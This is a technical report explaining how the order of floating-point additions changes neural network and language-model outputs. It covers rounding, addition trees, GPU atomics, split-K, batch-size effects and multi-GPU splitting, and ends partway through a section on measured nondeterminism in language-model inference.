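# How floating-point summation order changes neural network outputs, and how to estimate the worst case

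## Why the order of a floating-point sum matters

Almost all computers use floating-point arithmetic to calculate with fractions and with very large or very small numbers. A floating-point number stores a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that places the point, as in scientific notation. The sum of two such numbers often has more digits than the format can hold, so the processor rounds it to a nearby number that fits. In a long sum this happens at nearly every step, so the total can depend on the order in which the program adds the terms.

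Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums, and the hardware and software libraries usually determine their order, not the person who writes the network. The same network can therefore give slightly different numbers for the same input on two machines, or on two runs on one machine. Occasionally the difference changes the answer, such as the class assigned to a picture or a word in a generated sentence. This report covers how far summation order alone can change the output, so the network's trained weights and input stay fixed throughout.

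### Rounding

A textbook chapter, *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), writes every floating-point number as ±m × β^(e−t), where β is the base, m is a whole number of at most t digits and e is the exponent. Computers use base 2, but base 10 shows the same effects and is easier to read, so this example uses β = 10 and t = 3. This format can represent numbers with at most three significant digits, such as 3450 but not 1253.4. The gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. It is 1 from 100 to 1000 and 10 from 1000 to 10,000.

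Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which specifies how to round a result that falls between two available numbers. As *Half precision wave simulation* (2023) restates the rule, the processor must return the same number as if it had computed the exact result and then rounded it. It normally rounds to the nearest available number and, when two are equally near, takes the one whose last digit is even.

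The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, u is 0.005, because a number just above 1000 can be up to 5 away from the nearest multiple of ten. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) gives u as 2^−p for a binary format with p significant bits.

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u |
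|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

BF16, a common format for large neural networks, has the same exponent range as FP32 but far fewer digits of precision. *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) gives its precision as essentially three decimal digits, so three-digit decimal arithmetic is only a little coarser than the arithmetic these networks use.

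The usual mathematical model of one addition follows directly. Write fl(a + b) for the number that the computer returns. Then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

Hallman and Ipsen (2021) call this the standard model in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms*. It holds as long as no result is too large or too small for the format. The same a and b always give the same error d, because d depends only on how far the exact sum lies from the nearest available number. Computing b + a instead of a + b also gives the same d.

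Grouping does matter. (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) pass through different intermediate sums, and each of these rounds in its own way. In ordinary FP64 arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Hallman and Ipsen trace how such errors build up. After each addition, the error of the new partial sum is the errors of its two inputs, very slightly rescaled, plus a fresh error equal to the exact partial sum times d. To a close approximation the error of the whole is then

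s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + … + sₙdₙ,

where the s are the exact partial sums, one for each addition. The order decides which partial sums appear in this list. An order that passes through large partial sums on the way to a small total can lose the total altogether, even though every single rounding was tiny relative to the number that the processor rounded.

### Addition trees

A reduction combines many numbers into one, here always by addition. The reduction order is the sequence and grouping in which the terms are added, and it can be drawn as a tree. The leaves are the terms, each inner node is one addition followed by one rounding, and the root is the total. Sao, Miniskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* that every parallel sum has such a tree, and that programmers often choose its shape for speed. Two shapes are common. A one-at-a-time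 order adds each term in turn to a running total. A pairwise order splits the list in half, sums each half the same way and adds the two results. According to Monroe and Job (2020), in *Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms*, the C language defaults to the one-at-a-time order from left to right, while the numerical library NumPy and the language Julia default to the pairwise order.

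Monroe and Job also count the trees. Two trees are the same for this purpose if swapping the two inputs of some additions turns one into the other, since a swap cannot change the result. For one-at-a-time orders the count is short work: n terms have n! sequences, and exchanging the first two terms of a sequence changes nothing, which leaves n!/2. For trees of every shape, build them up term by term. A tree with n − 1 leaves has 2n − 3 nodes, counting leaves and additions together, and the next term can join at any of them. Each new term therefore multiplies the number of trees by 2n − 3, and the total is

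(2n − 3)!! = 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3).

A sum of four terms has 15 possible trees, of which 12 add the terms one at a time and three add them in pairs. Ten terms have more than 34 million trees. For a sum of 1,000 terms, an ordinary length in a neural network, the number of one-at-a-time orders alone has 2,568 digits.

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different notation, in which an order is a list of which pair to merge next. Four terms have 18 such lists, three more than the number of trees, because the two inner sums of a pairwise tree can be computed in either sequence. That sequence doesn't affect the total, so trees are the better unit for counting.

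Some hardware adds several terms in one operation and need not round after every pair. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2023) surveys such circuits, including those inside matrix-multiplication units. Manufacturers often leave the details undocumented. According to *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey of the field, this makes it very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on machine-learning cores. The model above, with one rounding per pair, is exact for ordinary IEEE additions but is only an assumption for these circuits.

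### Four terms, fifteen trees

Take the terms 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 in three-digit decimal arithmetic. Their exact sum is 8. The table lists all 15 trees, with a prime on one of the fours to tell them apart. Trees that differ only by swapping the two fours share a row.

| Order | Trees | Partial sums after rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1000 + 4) + 4′) − 1000 | 2 | 1000, 1000 | 0 |
| ((1000 + 4) − 1000) + 4′ | 2 | 1000, 0 | 4 |
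| (1000 + 4) + (4′ − 1000) | 2 | 1000, −996 | 4 |
| ((1000 − 1000) + 4) + 4′ | 2 | 0, 4 | 8 |
| ((4 − 1000) + 1000) + 4′ | 2 | −996, 4 | 8 |
| ((4 − 1000) + 4′) + 1000 | 2 | −996, −992 | 8 |
| (1000 − 1000) + (4 + 4′) | 1 | 0, 8 | 8 |
| ((4 + 4′) − 1000) + 1000 | 1 | 8, −992 | 8 |
| ((4 + 4′) + 1000) − 1000 | 1 | 8, 1010 | 10 |

Two trees give 0, four give 4, eight give the exact sum of 8, and one gives 10. All of the rounding errors occur just above 1000, where representable numbers are 10 apart. For example, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds back to 1000 and loses the 4. More than half of the trees are exact because −1000 + 4 is −996, which has three digits and needs no rounding.

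The total of 10 comes from rounding up. The fours first make 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010, which makes the sum too large. (Some explanations of floating point say the computer drops surplus digits. Under that rule, 1008 would become 1000 and this tree would also give 0.) It is common advice to add small terms together before adding a large one because, as Monroe and Job explain, their combined total may be big enough to change the rounded result. Here that helps but doesn't guarantee the exact sum, since starting with 4 + 4′ gives 8 or 10 depending on which large term comes next.

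Each rounding in the table has a relative error of at most 0.4 per cent, within the 0.5 per cent limit given by u. But the computed total is 0 instead of 8, an error of 100 per cent. The rounding errors are small compared with 1000, but the 1000 cancels, and they are large compared with the correct total of 8.

Suppose a simple classifier outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 5 and "no" otherwise. With the exact sum, the output is "yes". Nine of the summation trees also give "yes", but the six whose result is 0 or 4 give "no".

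I chose these numbers to make the effect obvious, but it also occurs in binary arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds eight FP64 numbers, 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives. Their exact sum is zero, but adding them from left to right in 10,000 random shuffles gave 102 different totals, the largest about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. There may be more than 102 possible totals, because eight terms can be added one at a time in 20,160 distinct orders and the shuffles could not have covered them all.

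### Where a network adds

A linear layer in a neural network computes each output by taking the dot product of the inputs and a set of weights, which means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products. It then adds a constant called the bias. For a batch of inputs, these dot products form a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M × K matrix by the transpose of an N × K matrix takes M × N dot products, each a sum of K terms (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *CertiSum*). A convolution, the corresponding operation in many image networks, also consists of dot products, each between a small filter and a patch of the image. With a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels, every output is a sum of 2,304 products.

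Attention, which a language model uses to relate each token (a word or piece of a word) to others, contains several sums. The model scores each pair of tokens with a dot product, which is a sum of products. It then exponentiates the scores, divides them by their total, and uses the results as weights in another sum over the tokens. Fast implementations process the tokens in blocks, and Rhyner and colleagues note that the exact bits of the output depend on the block boundaries and the order in which the program processes the blocks.

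Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a network within a steady range, using an average over many values. RMSNorm, a common variant in language models, divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squares. Thinking Machines list RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention as the three operations in a language model that involve reductions. In graph neural networks, which work on data such as citation networks, each node adds up messages from its neighbours, which have no natural order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* that a widely used library adds these messages with atomic additions, which update a shared total one at a time in no fixed order.

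Some of these sums are more vulnerable than others to the error in the four-term example. The products in a dot product can have either sign, so large partial sums can cancel and leave a small total. The terms summed in attention denominators and the squares summed in RMSNorm are never negative, so their partial sums never decrease. The total cannot vanish the way 8 became 0, although a small term can still be lost when it is added to a large running total.

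Park and colleagues make the summation order part of a network's definition. They fix one order for each length of sum, and a layer then multiplies, adds the products in that order and adds the bias last. If the order changes, the same weights may define a different function. Their main result is that, for many common activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) and any summation order, every function between the floating-point inputs and outputs they consider has a network that represents it. But this result lets the designer choose weights to suit the order. It doesn't guarantee that a trained network will compute the same function on a machine that uses a different order, because its weights stay the same.

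### Logits and the margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and one way to generate text is to pick the token with the highest logit at each step. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose margin is zero.

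If the yes-or-no classifier's "yes" logit is this sum and its "no" logit is always 5, the logits in exact arithmetic are 8 and 5, and the margin is 3. The tree that gives 10 is wrong by 2, but it raises the "yes" logit, so the answer is still "yes". The trees that give 4 are too low by 4, which is more than the margin, so the answer changes to "no". Whether an error in a logit changes the answer therefore depends on the error's sign and on its size relative to the margin for that input.

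### Which orders count

A "worst case" is the largest error over some set of summation orders, and the literature uses three such sets. The observed orders are those that occurred in real runs. The reachable orders are those that a given program, machine and load can produce. The third set contains every possible order, which for n terms means all (2n − 3)!! summation trees.

Suppose a program keeps a running total and adds the four terms above in whatever order they arrive. It can use any of the 12 one-at-a-time orders but none of the pairwise ones. Two of the 12 orders give 0, an error of 8. Someone who ran the program five times might miss both, see 8, 8, 4, 8 and 8, and conclude that the largest error is 4.

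A different program always computes 1000 + 4 on one core and 4 − 1000 on another, then combines them. Only one summation tree is reachable, so every run returns 4, although the exact sum is 8. Users will see the runs agree perfectly, but the answer is always wrong. The worst case over all orders is an error of 8, which this program never produces.

The summation orders seen in repeated runs are a subset of those the machine can produce, which are in turn a subset of all possible orders. The largest error seen in repeated runs is therefore a lower bound on the machine's worst case, and the largest error over all orders is an upper bound, possibly a very loose one. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on a GPU and found that permutations they constructed themselves spread the result about three times as widely as 1,000 repeated runs did. Determining whether the GPU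 could ever have produced the wider spread requires knowledge of the hardware.

The size of an error also depends on the reference point. The worst of the 15 trees is off from the exact sum by 8, but two trees can differ from each other by as much as 10, because their totals range from 0 to 10. Distance from the exact sum measures accuracy, while two people comparing outputs from different machines see only the difference between those outputs.

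## What decides the order on real hardware

The library, the compiler and the chip each set part of the summation order. Run-to-run variation means that repeated runs of the same program on the same machine give different results. Cross-platform variation means that results differ between machines, libraries or settings, although each may repeat its own result exactly. Rhyner and colleagues point out that a program needs only a repeatable order to avoid run-to-run variation.

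### Vector lanes on a CPU

CPU cores have vector instructions, which carry out one operation on several numbers at once, each in its own lane. With eight lanes, a program sums a list by keeping eight running totals and combining them at the end. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, found this pattern in NumPy on two Intel processors and one from AMD. NumPy adds fewer than eight numbers one at a time. For 8 to 128 numbers, the first lane adds terms 0, 8, 16 and so on, the next adds terms 1, 9, 17 and so on, and the eight totals are then combined in pairs. Sao and colleagues reconstructed NumPy's summation order on an Apple M3 Max and also found eight running totals within each block of 128. NumPy's default "pairwise" order therefore adds in pairs only after the lanes have their totals.

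The lanes cause no variation between runs, because the processor executes the same instructions every time, but they can cause variation between platforms, depending on the library. NumPy's plain sum used the same summation tree on all three of Xie and colleagues' processors, but its matrix-vector product did not. For an 8 × 8 matrix, two of the processors used two running totals per output and the third used one.

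The outputs of whole networks vary in the same way. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlögl and colleagues ran one TensorFlow program on 75 platforms with Intel-type processors. The platforms fell into as many as 26 groups with different outputs, and the boundaries followed the generation of vector instructions each processor supports.

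Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra then ran a small FP32 image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three processor designs. With the standard kernels (programs that each carry out one operation, such as a convolution), all four boards produced identical output bits on 1,000 images despite the different processors. Switching one board to a different set of kernels changed the output for every image. On average, only the first 15 of the 23 stored fraction bits still agreed, though no predicted label changed.

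The number of CPU threads can also affect the order. Intel guarantees bit-identical repeats from its oneMKL library only while the program, the vector instruction type and the thread count stay fixed, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

### Recovering the tree from outputs

Libraries seldom document their summation orders. Xie and colleagues recovered NumPy's with FPRev, a tool that needs only a program's outputs. It gives the program a list of ones with term i replaced by a huge number M and term j by −M. In FP32, M is 2¹²⁷, so adding a few thousand ones leaves it unchanged.

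Any 1s that the program adds to M or −M before M and −M cancel are lost. Any 1s added afterwards survive, so the output is the number of terms outside the smallest subtree that contains both i and j. Subtracting the output from n gives the number of leaves in that subtree.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds eight terms two at a time. It computes term 0 + term 1, adds the result to a running total, and repeats this for each remaining pair.

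| Position of M | Position of −M | Output | Leaves in the smallest shared subtree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

With M at position 2 and −M at position 4, M absorbs terms 0, 1 and 3, and −M absorbs term 5. The two then cancel, and the program adds terms 6 and 7 to get 2. FPRev builds the tree from the smallest subtrees upwards. It pairs term 0 with term 1 and term 2 with term 3, joins these pairs into a subtree of four leaves, and continues up to the root.

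This procedure can distinguish any two different trees, because they must differ in the size of at least one such subtree. Testing every pair of positions takes n(n − 1)/2 runs, or 499,500 for 1,000 terms. FPRev skips pairs whose results follow from earlier runs, so a sum taken one term at a time from left to right needs only n − 1 runs, or 999. It assumes that the order is fixed and doesn't depend on the values. Each analysis recovers the tree for only one sum length, and the same library may use a different tree for another length.

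### Thread blocks and atomic additions

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. On NVIDIA hardware, 32 threads form a warp, and up to 1,024 threads form a block, which stays on one of the GPU's processors until it finishes. Yang and colleagues describe three levels of addition inside a block. Each thread adds its own values, the threads of each warp combine their partial sums, and then the warps combine theirs through memory that the block shares. The layout of the data across threads determines the order of addition at all three levels. A compiler may change the summation tree by choosing another layout for speed, but the compiled program uses the same tree in every run.

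The blocks run independently and finish in no guaranteed order. A program can safely merge their partial sums by storing them and then starting another kernel that adds them in a fixed order. It can also use atomic addition, in which each block adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware prevents updates from overwriting each other but applies them in the order they arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists some factors that affect this order: which warps are waiting for memory, what the caches contain, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. These change between runs of the same program, so atomic addition causes true run-to-run variation.

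Even so, only the order in which the blocks merge can vary. Suppose a program sums 1,000 terms in eight blocks of 125 and merges them atomically into a total that starts at zero. Each block's partial sum is the same in every run. The eight partial sums can join the total one at a time in any order, which gives 8!/2 = 20,160 reachable trees. For 1,000 separate terms added this way, the number of trees would have 2,568 digits. Of the 999 additions that combine the terms, 992 take place inside the blocks and round the same way every time, so only the seven that merge the blocks can differ between runs.

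With two blocks, only one summation tree is reachable, so the result repeats exactly even though the program uses atomic addition. By contrast, the graph neural network library that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested adds each neighbour's message atomically, so the messages from 20 neighbours can be added in up to 20!/2 distinct orders, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

### How far the atomic order moves

An earlier paper from the same group, *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), models an atomic sum as adding the terms one at a time in a random order. In 2025 Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured the order directly. They used atomic addition to sum 20 lists of one million FP64 numbers, ran each test ten times, and logged the order in which the blocks updated the total. They did this with the GPU otherwise idle and again with a matrix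 multiplication running alongside.

They compared orders using Kendall's tau. For two runs, take every pair of blocks and check whether the two blocks arrived in the same sequence both times. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. The share of pairs that appear in the same order in both is (1 + τ)/2.

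On a GH200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, tau between two runs without the extra load ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, and its distribution peaked at 0.66. Tau between a run with the load and one without it ranged from 0.32 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.67. About 66 to 85 per cent of pairs were therefore in the same order in both runs in the first comparison, and 66 to 87 per cent in the second.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that the load significantly influences the order, but the GH200 ranges support a modest effect at most. I would expect a large effect to lower tau, because loaded runs would resemble unloaded runs less than unloaded runs resemble each other. The two ranges almost coincide, and the one with the load is very slightly higher. The distribution did change from one peak to two, so the load may sometimes change the pattern of arrivals on the GPU. Measuring tau between pairs of loaded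 runs would help settle this by showing whether they form a group of their own. The same researchers did, however, find background loads that changed a classifier's answers.

The measurements are also evidence against treating the arrival order as random. For 100 blocks, two random orders would have a tau between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95 per cent of cases, and this range narrows as the number of blocks grows. The lowest tau on the GH200 was well above this range. Random permutations therefore include many orders that the GPU seldom or never produces.

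Partitioning the GPU had a clearer effect. The GH200 can operate as up to seven smaller GPUs, and tau was higher on partitions with fewer processors and more widely spread on larger ones, possibly because a small partition runs fewer blocks at once, so they have fewer chances to overtake one another. Capping the chip's power made no notable difference.

### Split-K: one dot product, several blocks

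In an ordinary matrix multiplication, each block computes every dot product in one tile of the output from start to finish, so there are no partial sums to merge across blocks. This works well when the output is large enough to keep the whole GPU busy.

In *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, Balusamy and Mohan (2026) study a case where the output has too few tiles to occupy the whole GPU. LoRA adapts a language model to a task by adding small matrices to its layers, and one of these reduces each token's long vector to perhaps 16 numbers. For 256 tokens, the output may fill only eight tiles, and so use only eight blocks, on a GPU with 188 processors. Split-K divides each dot product, whose length is K, among several blocks, so an eight-way split uses 64 blocks instead of eight. For a single token, split-K cut the time of this operation from 14.16 to 4.08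 microseconds.

Split-K always changes the summation tree, because it replaces one long sum with several shorter ones that are then merged. Whether the result also changes from run to run depends on how the kernel merges the partial sums. Balusamy and Mohan recorded the inputs to 27,440 of these operations and replayed each five times, comparing the last four results with the first. With an atomic merge, 97.61 per cent of the comparisons showed a difference somewhere in the output, although the mean difference was about 10⁻⁸. They saw no differences with an unsplit kernel, or with an eight-way split in which the last block to finish added all the partial sums in a fixed order.

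NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, also has split-K kernels that merge in a fixed order. Its code is closed, so Yang and colleagues inferred the order with a test similar to FPRev's. For a dot product of 576 terms, they put a tiny number at position 0 and moved an adjacent pair of large numbers, +L and −L, through the remaining positions. While the pair was in the same part as the tiny number, the tiny number was rounded away when added to +L, and the output was zero. When the pair reached position 192, the tiny number remained in the output, which showed that a new part began there. The full test found three parts of 192 terms each, whose sums are then added by a separate kernel. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists split-K as a source of nondeterminism because the merge order depends on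 thread scheduling, which is true of atomic merges but not of these cuBLAS kernels.

### Kernel choice and batch size

A library usually has many kernels for the same operation and picks one based on the shapes of the matrices. The rule cuBLAS uses is not public. Some differences between kernels don't affect the summation order. Yang and colleagues explain that changing the size of the output tile, for example, only moves work between threads, because each output still has its own running total. Moving the split-K cuts changes the order, and so does using a hardware instruction that adds a different number of products at once.

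The shape depends on the batch size, because a server that handles several requests together stacks their tokens as rows of one matrix. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, splits the LoRA operation above into 64 parts for fewer than 128 rows and 8 parts for 128 or more. One extra row can therefore change the summation tree for every request in the batch.

Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the others in its batch. The fixed request's result often changed with the number of other requests, but never with their text. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave bit-identical results. When the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the result, apparently because the library used the same kernels regardless of batch size.

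Balusamy and Mohan found the same distinction in generated text. With their fixed-order kernel, repeated runs at the same batch size produced identical tokens in all 4,608 comparisons. But about 39 per cent of the outputs at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 differed from those at a batch size of 1.

A busy server may return different answers to the same prompt because the batch shape can change between requests, which changes the summation order. This is not run-to-run variation, since the server would repeat either result if it received the same batch shape again. Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by using one order for every batch size.

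A software update can also change the kernel. Cankaya found identical results on an A100 GPU under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. A language model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 per cent between versions 11.8 and 12.1. He attributes this difference to cuBLAS selecting different kernels.

### Dividing a layer among GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer's weight matrix, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to split it. In a column-parallel layer, each GPU computes the full dot products for some of the outputs. In a row-parallel layer, each GPU computes only part of every dot product, so the GPUs must add their partial results.

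For a row-parallel dot product of 4,096 terms, two GPUs each add 2,048 terms and then merge two partial sums, while four GPUs each add 1,024 terms and merge four. The summation tree changes with the number of GPUs even if the merge always follows the same order. Zhang and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs in every setting.

They conclude that column-parallel layers are unaffected, since the GPUs have no partial sums to combine. This holds only if each GPU sums in the same order for its narrower matrix as it would for the full one. A library that selects kernels by shape doesn't guarantee that.

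Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different GPUs and passes the results along, so it doesn't split any sum between GPUs. Cankaya confirmed that a model divided this way produced bit-identical outputs on one, two and four GPUs. Tensor parallelism merges results between GPUs, but this need not cause variation from run to run. Cankaya's repeated runs under tensor parallelism matched exactly as long as the number of GPUs stayed the same, although Zhang and colleagues describe such merges as often nondeterministic.

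### Orders fixed in silicon

The matrix-multiply units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, are the lowest level of the stack. For low-precision inputs such as FP16, they add several products to a running total in one step. Xie and colleagues applied FPRev to PyTorch's matrix multiplication and found that each step adds four products on the V100, eight on the A100 and 16 on the H100. A dot product of 32 terms therefore takes eight steps on the V100 and two on the H100.

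Within a step, the hardware lines up all the terms with the largest one, cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width, and adds what remains as whole numbers. Whole-number addition is exact, so the order of the terms within a step doesn't affect the result. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with an automatic theorem prover.

A result that doesn't depend on order can still be inaccurate. Take the terms 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 again, and suppose a unit lines them up with 1000 and keeps only the first three digits of each. It cuts both fours to zero, so it returns 0 instead of 8 in any order. Real units keep more digits, but the number of digits varies between chips, and so does the number of products added in a step. Two generations of GPU can therefore produce different results even when they run the same software.

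Outside researchers have had to work out these details by experiment. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes testing every subset of the 16 products in one instruction on NVIDIA's Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100. Each test sets the products in a subset to values that cancel. If the total doesn't change, the hardware must add that subset on its own before combining it with the rest.

Software can choose and chain instructions, but it can't change the summation order inside one. The units therefore contribute to variation across platforms but not between runs. Manufacturing differences don't seem to matter either. Cankaya compared A100 cards from two cloud providers and found identical outputs.

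### Does GPU inference vary from run to run?

Cankaya found that repeated runs on GPUs were identical to the last bit unless a kernel used floating-point atomic addition, provided the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and number of GPUs were fixed. This contradicts the common belief that GPUs are inherently nondeterministic because they do so much in parallel. Cankaya tested unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without special determinism settings, using models from several families and number formats from BF16 down to four-bit integers.

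The exceptions were some models with integer weights. One version of Qwen 3 8B gave different results on each run with a kernel that merged partial sums atomically. When Cankaya switched to another kernel, keeping the same weights and GPU, the model gave identical results on every run.

The graph neural network library and vLLM's LoRA kernel still use atomic addition, although Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had found no popular library that does. Cankaya's results cover only language models on NVIDIA GPUs. Whether a network's outputs vary from run to run therefore depends on its kernels. Replaying one kernel on identical inputs, as Balusamy and Mohan did, is a direct way to check.

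## How a rounding difference becomes a different prediction

### The flip condition

Suppose a classifier gives one class the highest logit, x, and a rival class a lower logit, y. A second summation order changes x by s and y by t. The rival overtakes only if y + t > x + s, which rearranges to

t − s > x − y.

The right-hand side is never smaller than the margin, because the margin is the lead over the closest rival. The predicted class can therefore change, or flip, only if the new order shifts the difference between two logits by more than the margin. (If the shift exactly equals the margin, the logits tie and the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties.) Changes that both logits share cancel out, so an order that raises every logit by 0.3 does not change the prediction, even when the margin is 0.01.

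If no logit moves by more than ε, the difference between two logits changes by at most 2ε, which happens when the higher one falls by ε and the lower one rises by ε. The prediction therefore can't change if the margin between the top two logits is above 2ε. *MarginGate* (2026), which recomputes only the risky steps of a language model, starts from this rule, as do certificates that a prediction can't change. A margin below 2ε allows the prediction to change but doesn't guarantee that it will.

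*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where a language model running in BF16 favoured different next words in two runs, even though the preceding text was the same. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the second, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The difference between two logits, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" led by about 0.125 nats in the first run and the two words were practically tied in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single-step shift in one logit in that range would explain the whole change.

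### From layer to layer

A rounding difference in an early layer passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the logits. In a linear layer with weight matrix W, a difference δ in the inputs becomes Wδ in the outputs, plus any new difference from the layer's own sums. The weights may enlarge or shrink δ, depending on its direction. The last layer has one weight vector per token and computes each token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the final hidden vector (the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce). A difference δ in the hidden vector shifts the gap between the logits of tokens a and b by (w_a − w_b) · δ, where w_a and w_b are their weight vectors.

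In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) traced errors through five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model in FP32 as a reference, fed the same tokens to a BF16 version, and compared the two after every layer. Each layer's error combined new rounding error, error from the layer below, and error from the KV cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens. An error in the cache can re-enter the computation at every later step. The total error grew roughly exponentially with depth, and some layers contributed far more than others. The study measured distance from an FP32 result, not the difference between two summation orders, but such a difference also passes from layer to layer and through the KV cache.

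Storing results at lower precision often removes a difference. Zhu and colleagues examined the GPU instructions and found that most kernels in a BF16 model add in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they store the result. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a program rounds to BF16 after every addition, adding the small terms first gives 1.0078 and adding them last gives 1. In FP32 both orders give the same total, which rounds to 1.0078 in BF16.

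This damping fails when two FP32 totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary. They then round to neighbouring BF16 numbers, which are 0.0078 apart just above 1. Two totals in this range that differ by 10⁻⁶ straddle a boundary about once in 7,800 cases, and rounding then makes their difference about 7,800 times larger. The average difference therefore stays the same, but it is concentrated in rare, large jumps. If a layer outputs 4,096 such numbers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one changes, and the next linear layer can spread that change to all of its outputs.

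In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured margins that show both effects. They ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text both by itself and in a batch of 32, and compared the margins at 32,640 positions.

| Format | Standard deviation of the change in margin | Smallest non-zero change | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.0625 | 320 |
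| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.000001 | 0 |

In BF16 and FP16, about half of the margins did not change. The smallest non-zero change was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These factors equal the ratios between the formats' spacings.

Two runs of a BF16 model differ only if the order of some sum changes, and the storage format then strongly affects how large the difference becomes. Rounding to BF16 always gives the same result for the same number, and Cankaya's tests showed that a BF16 model repeats its output exactly if every sum keeps its order. Zhu and colleagues conclude that irreproducibility comes from rounding at the end of each kernel and not from the arithmetic inside it. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that rounding to BF16 accounts for nearly all of the distance from the FP32 result in most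 kernels, with attention the main exception.

Some networks also contain steps where a small difference can abruptly become a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The flip condition also applies to this ranking. If a rounding difference changes the ranking at the cut-off, a different expert processes the token, and the layer's output may change by much more than a rounding step. The language models in the experiments described here have no such routers, so their flip rates don't measure how often this happens.

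### After the first changed token

A language model adds each chosen token to its input before it chooses the next. Once two runs pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and their later differences no longer come from rounding alone. The two runs may still reach the same final answer in different words.

A small chance of a flip per token adds up over a long text. If each token flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is

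1 − (1 − p)^L.

For p = 0.1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent after 100 tokens and 63 per cent after 1,000. The risk is especially high for reasoning models because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### How often language models change their output

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models always picked the token with the highest logit, so with exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same text for a given problem in every configuration.

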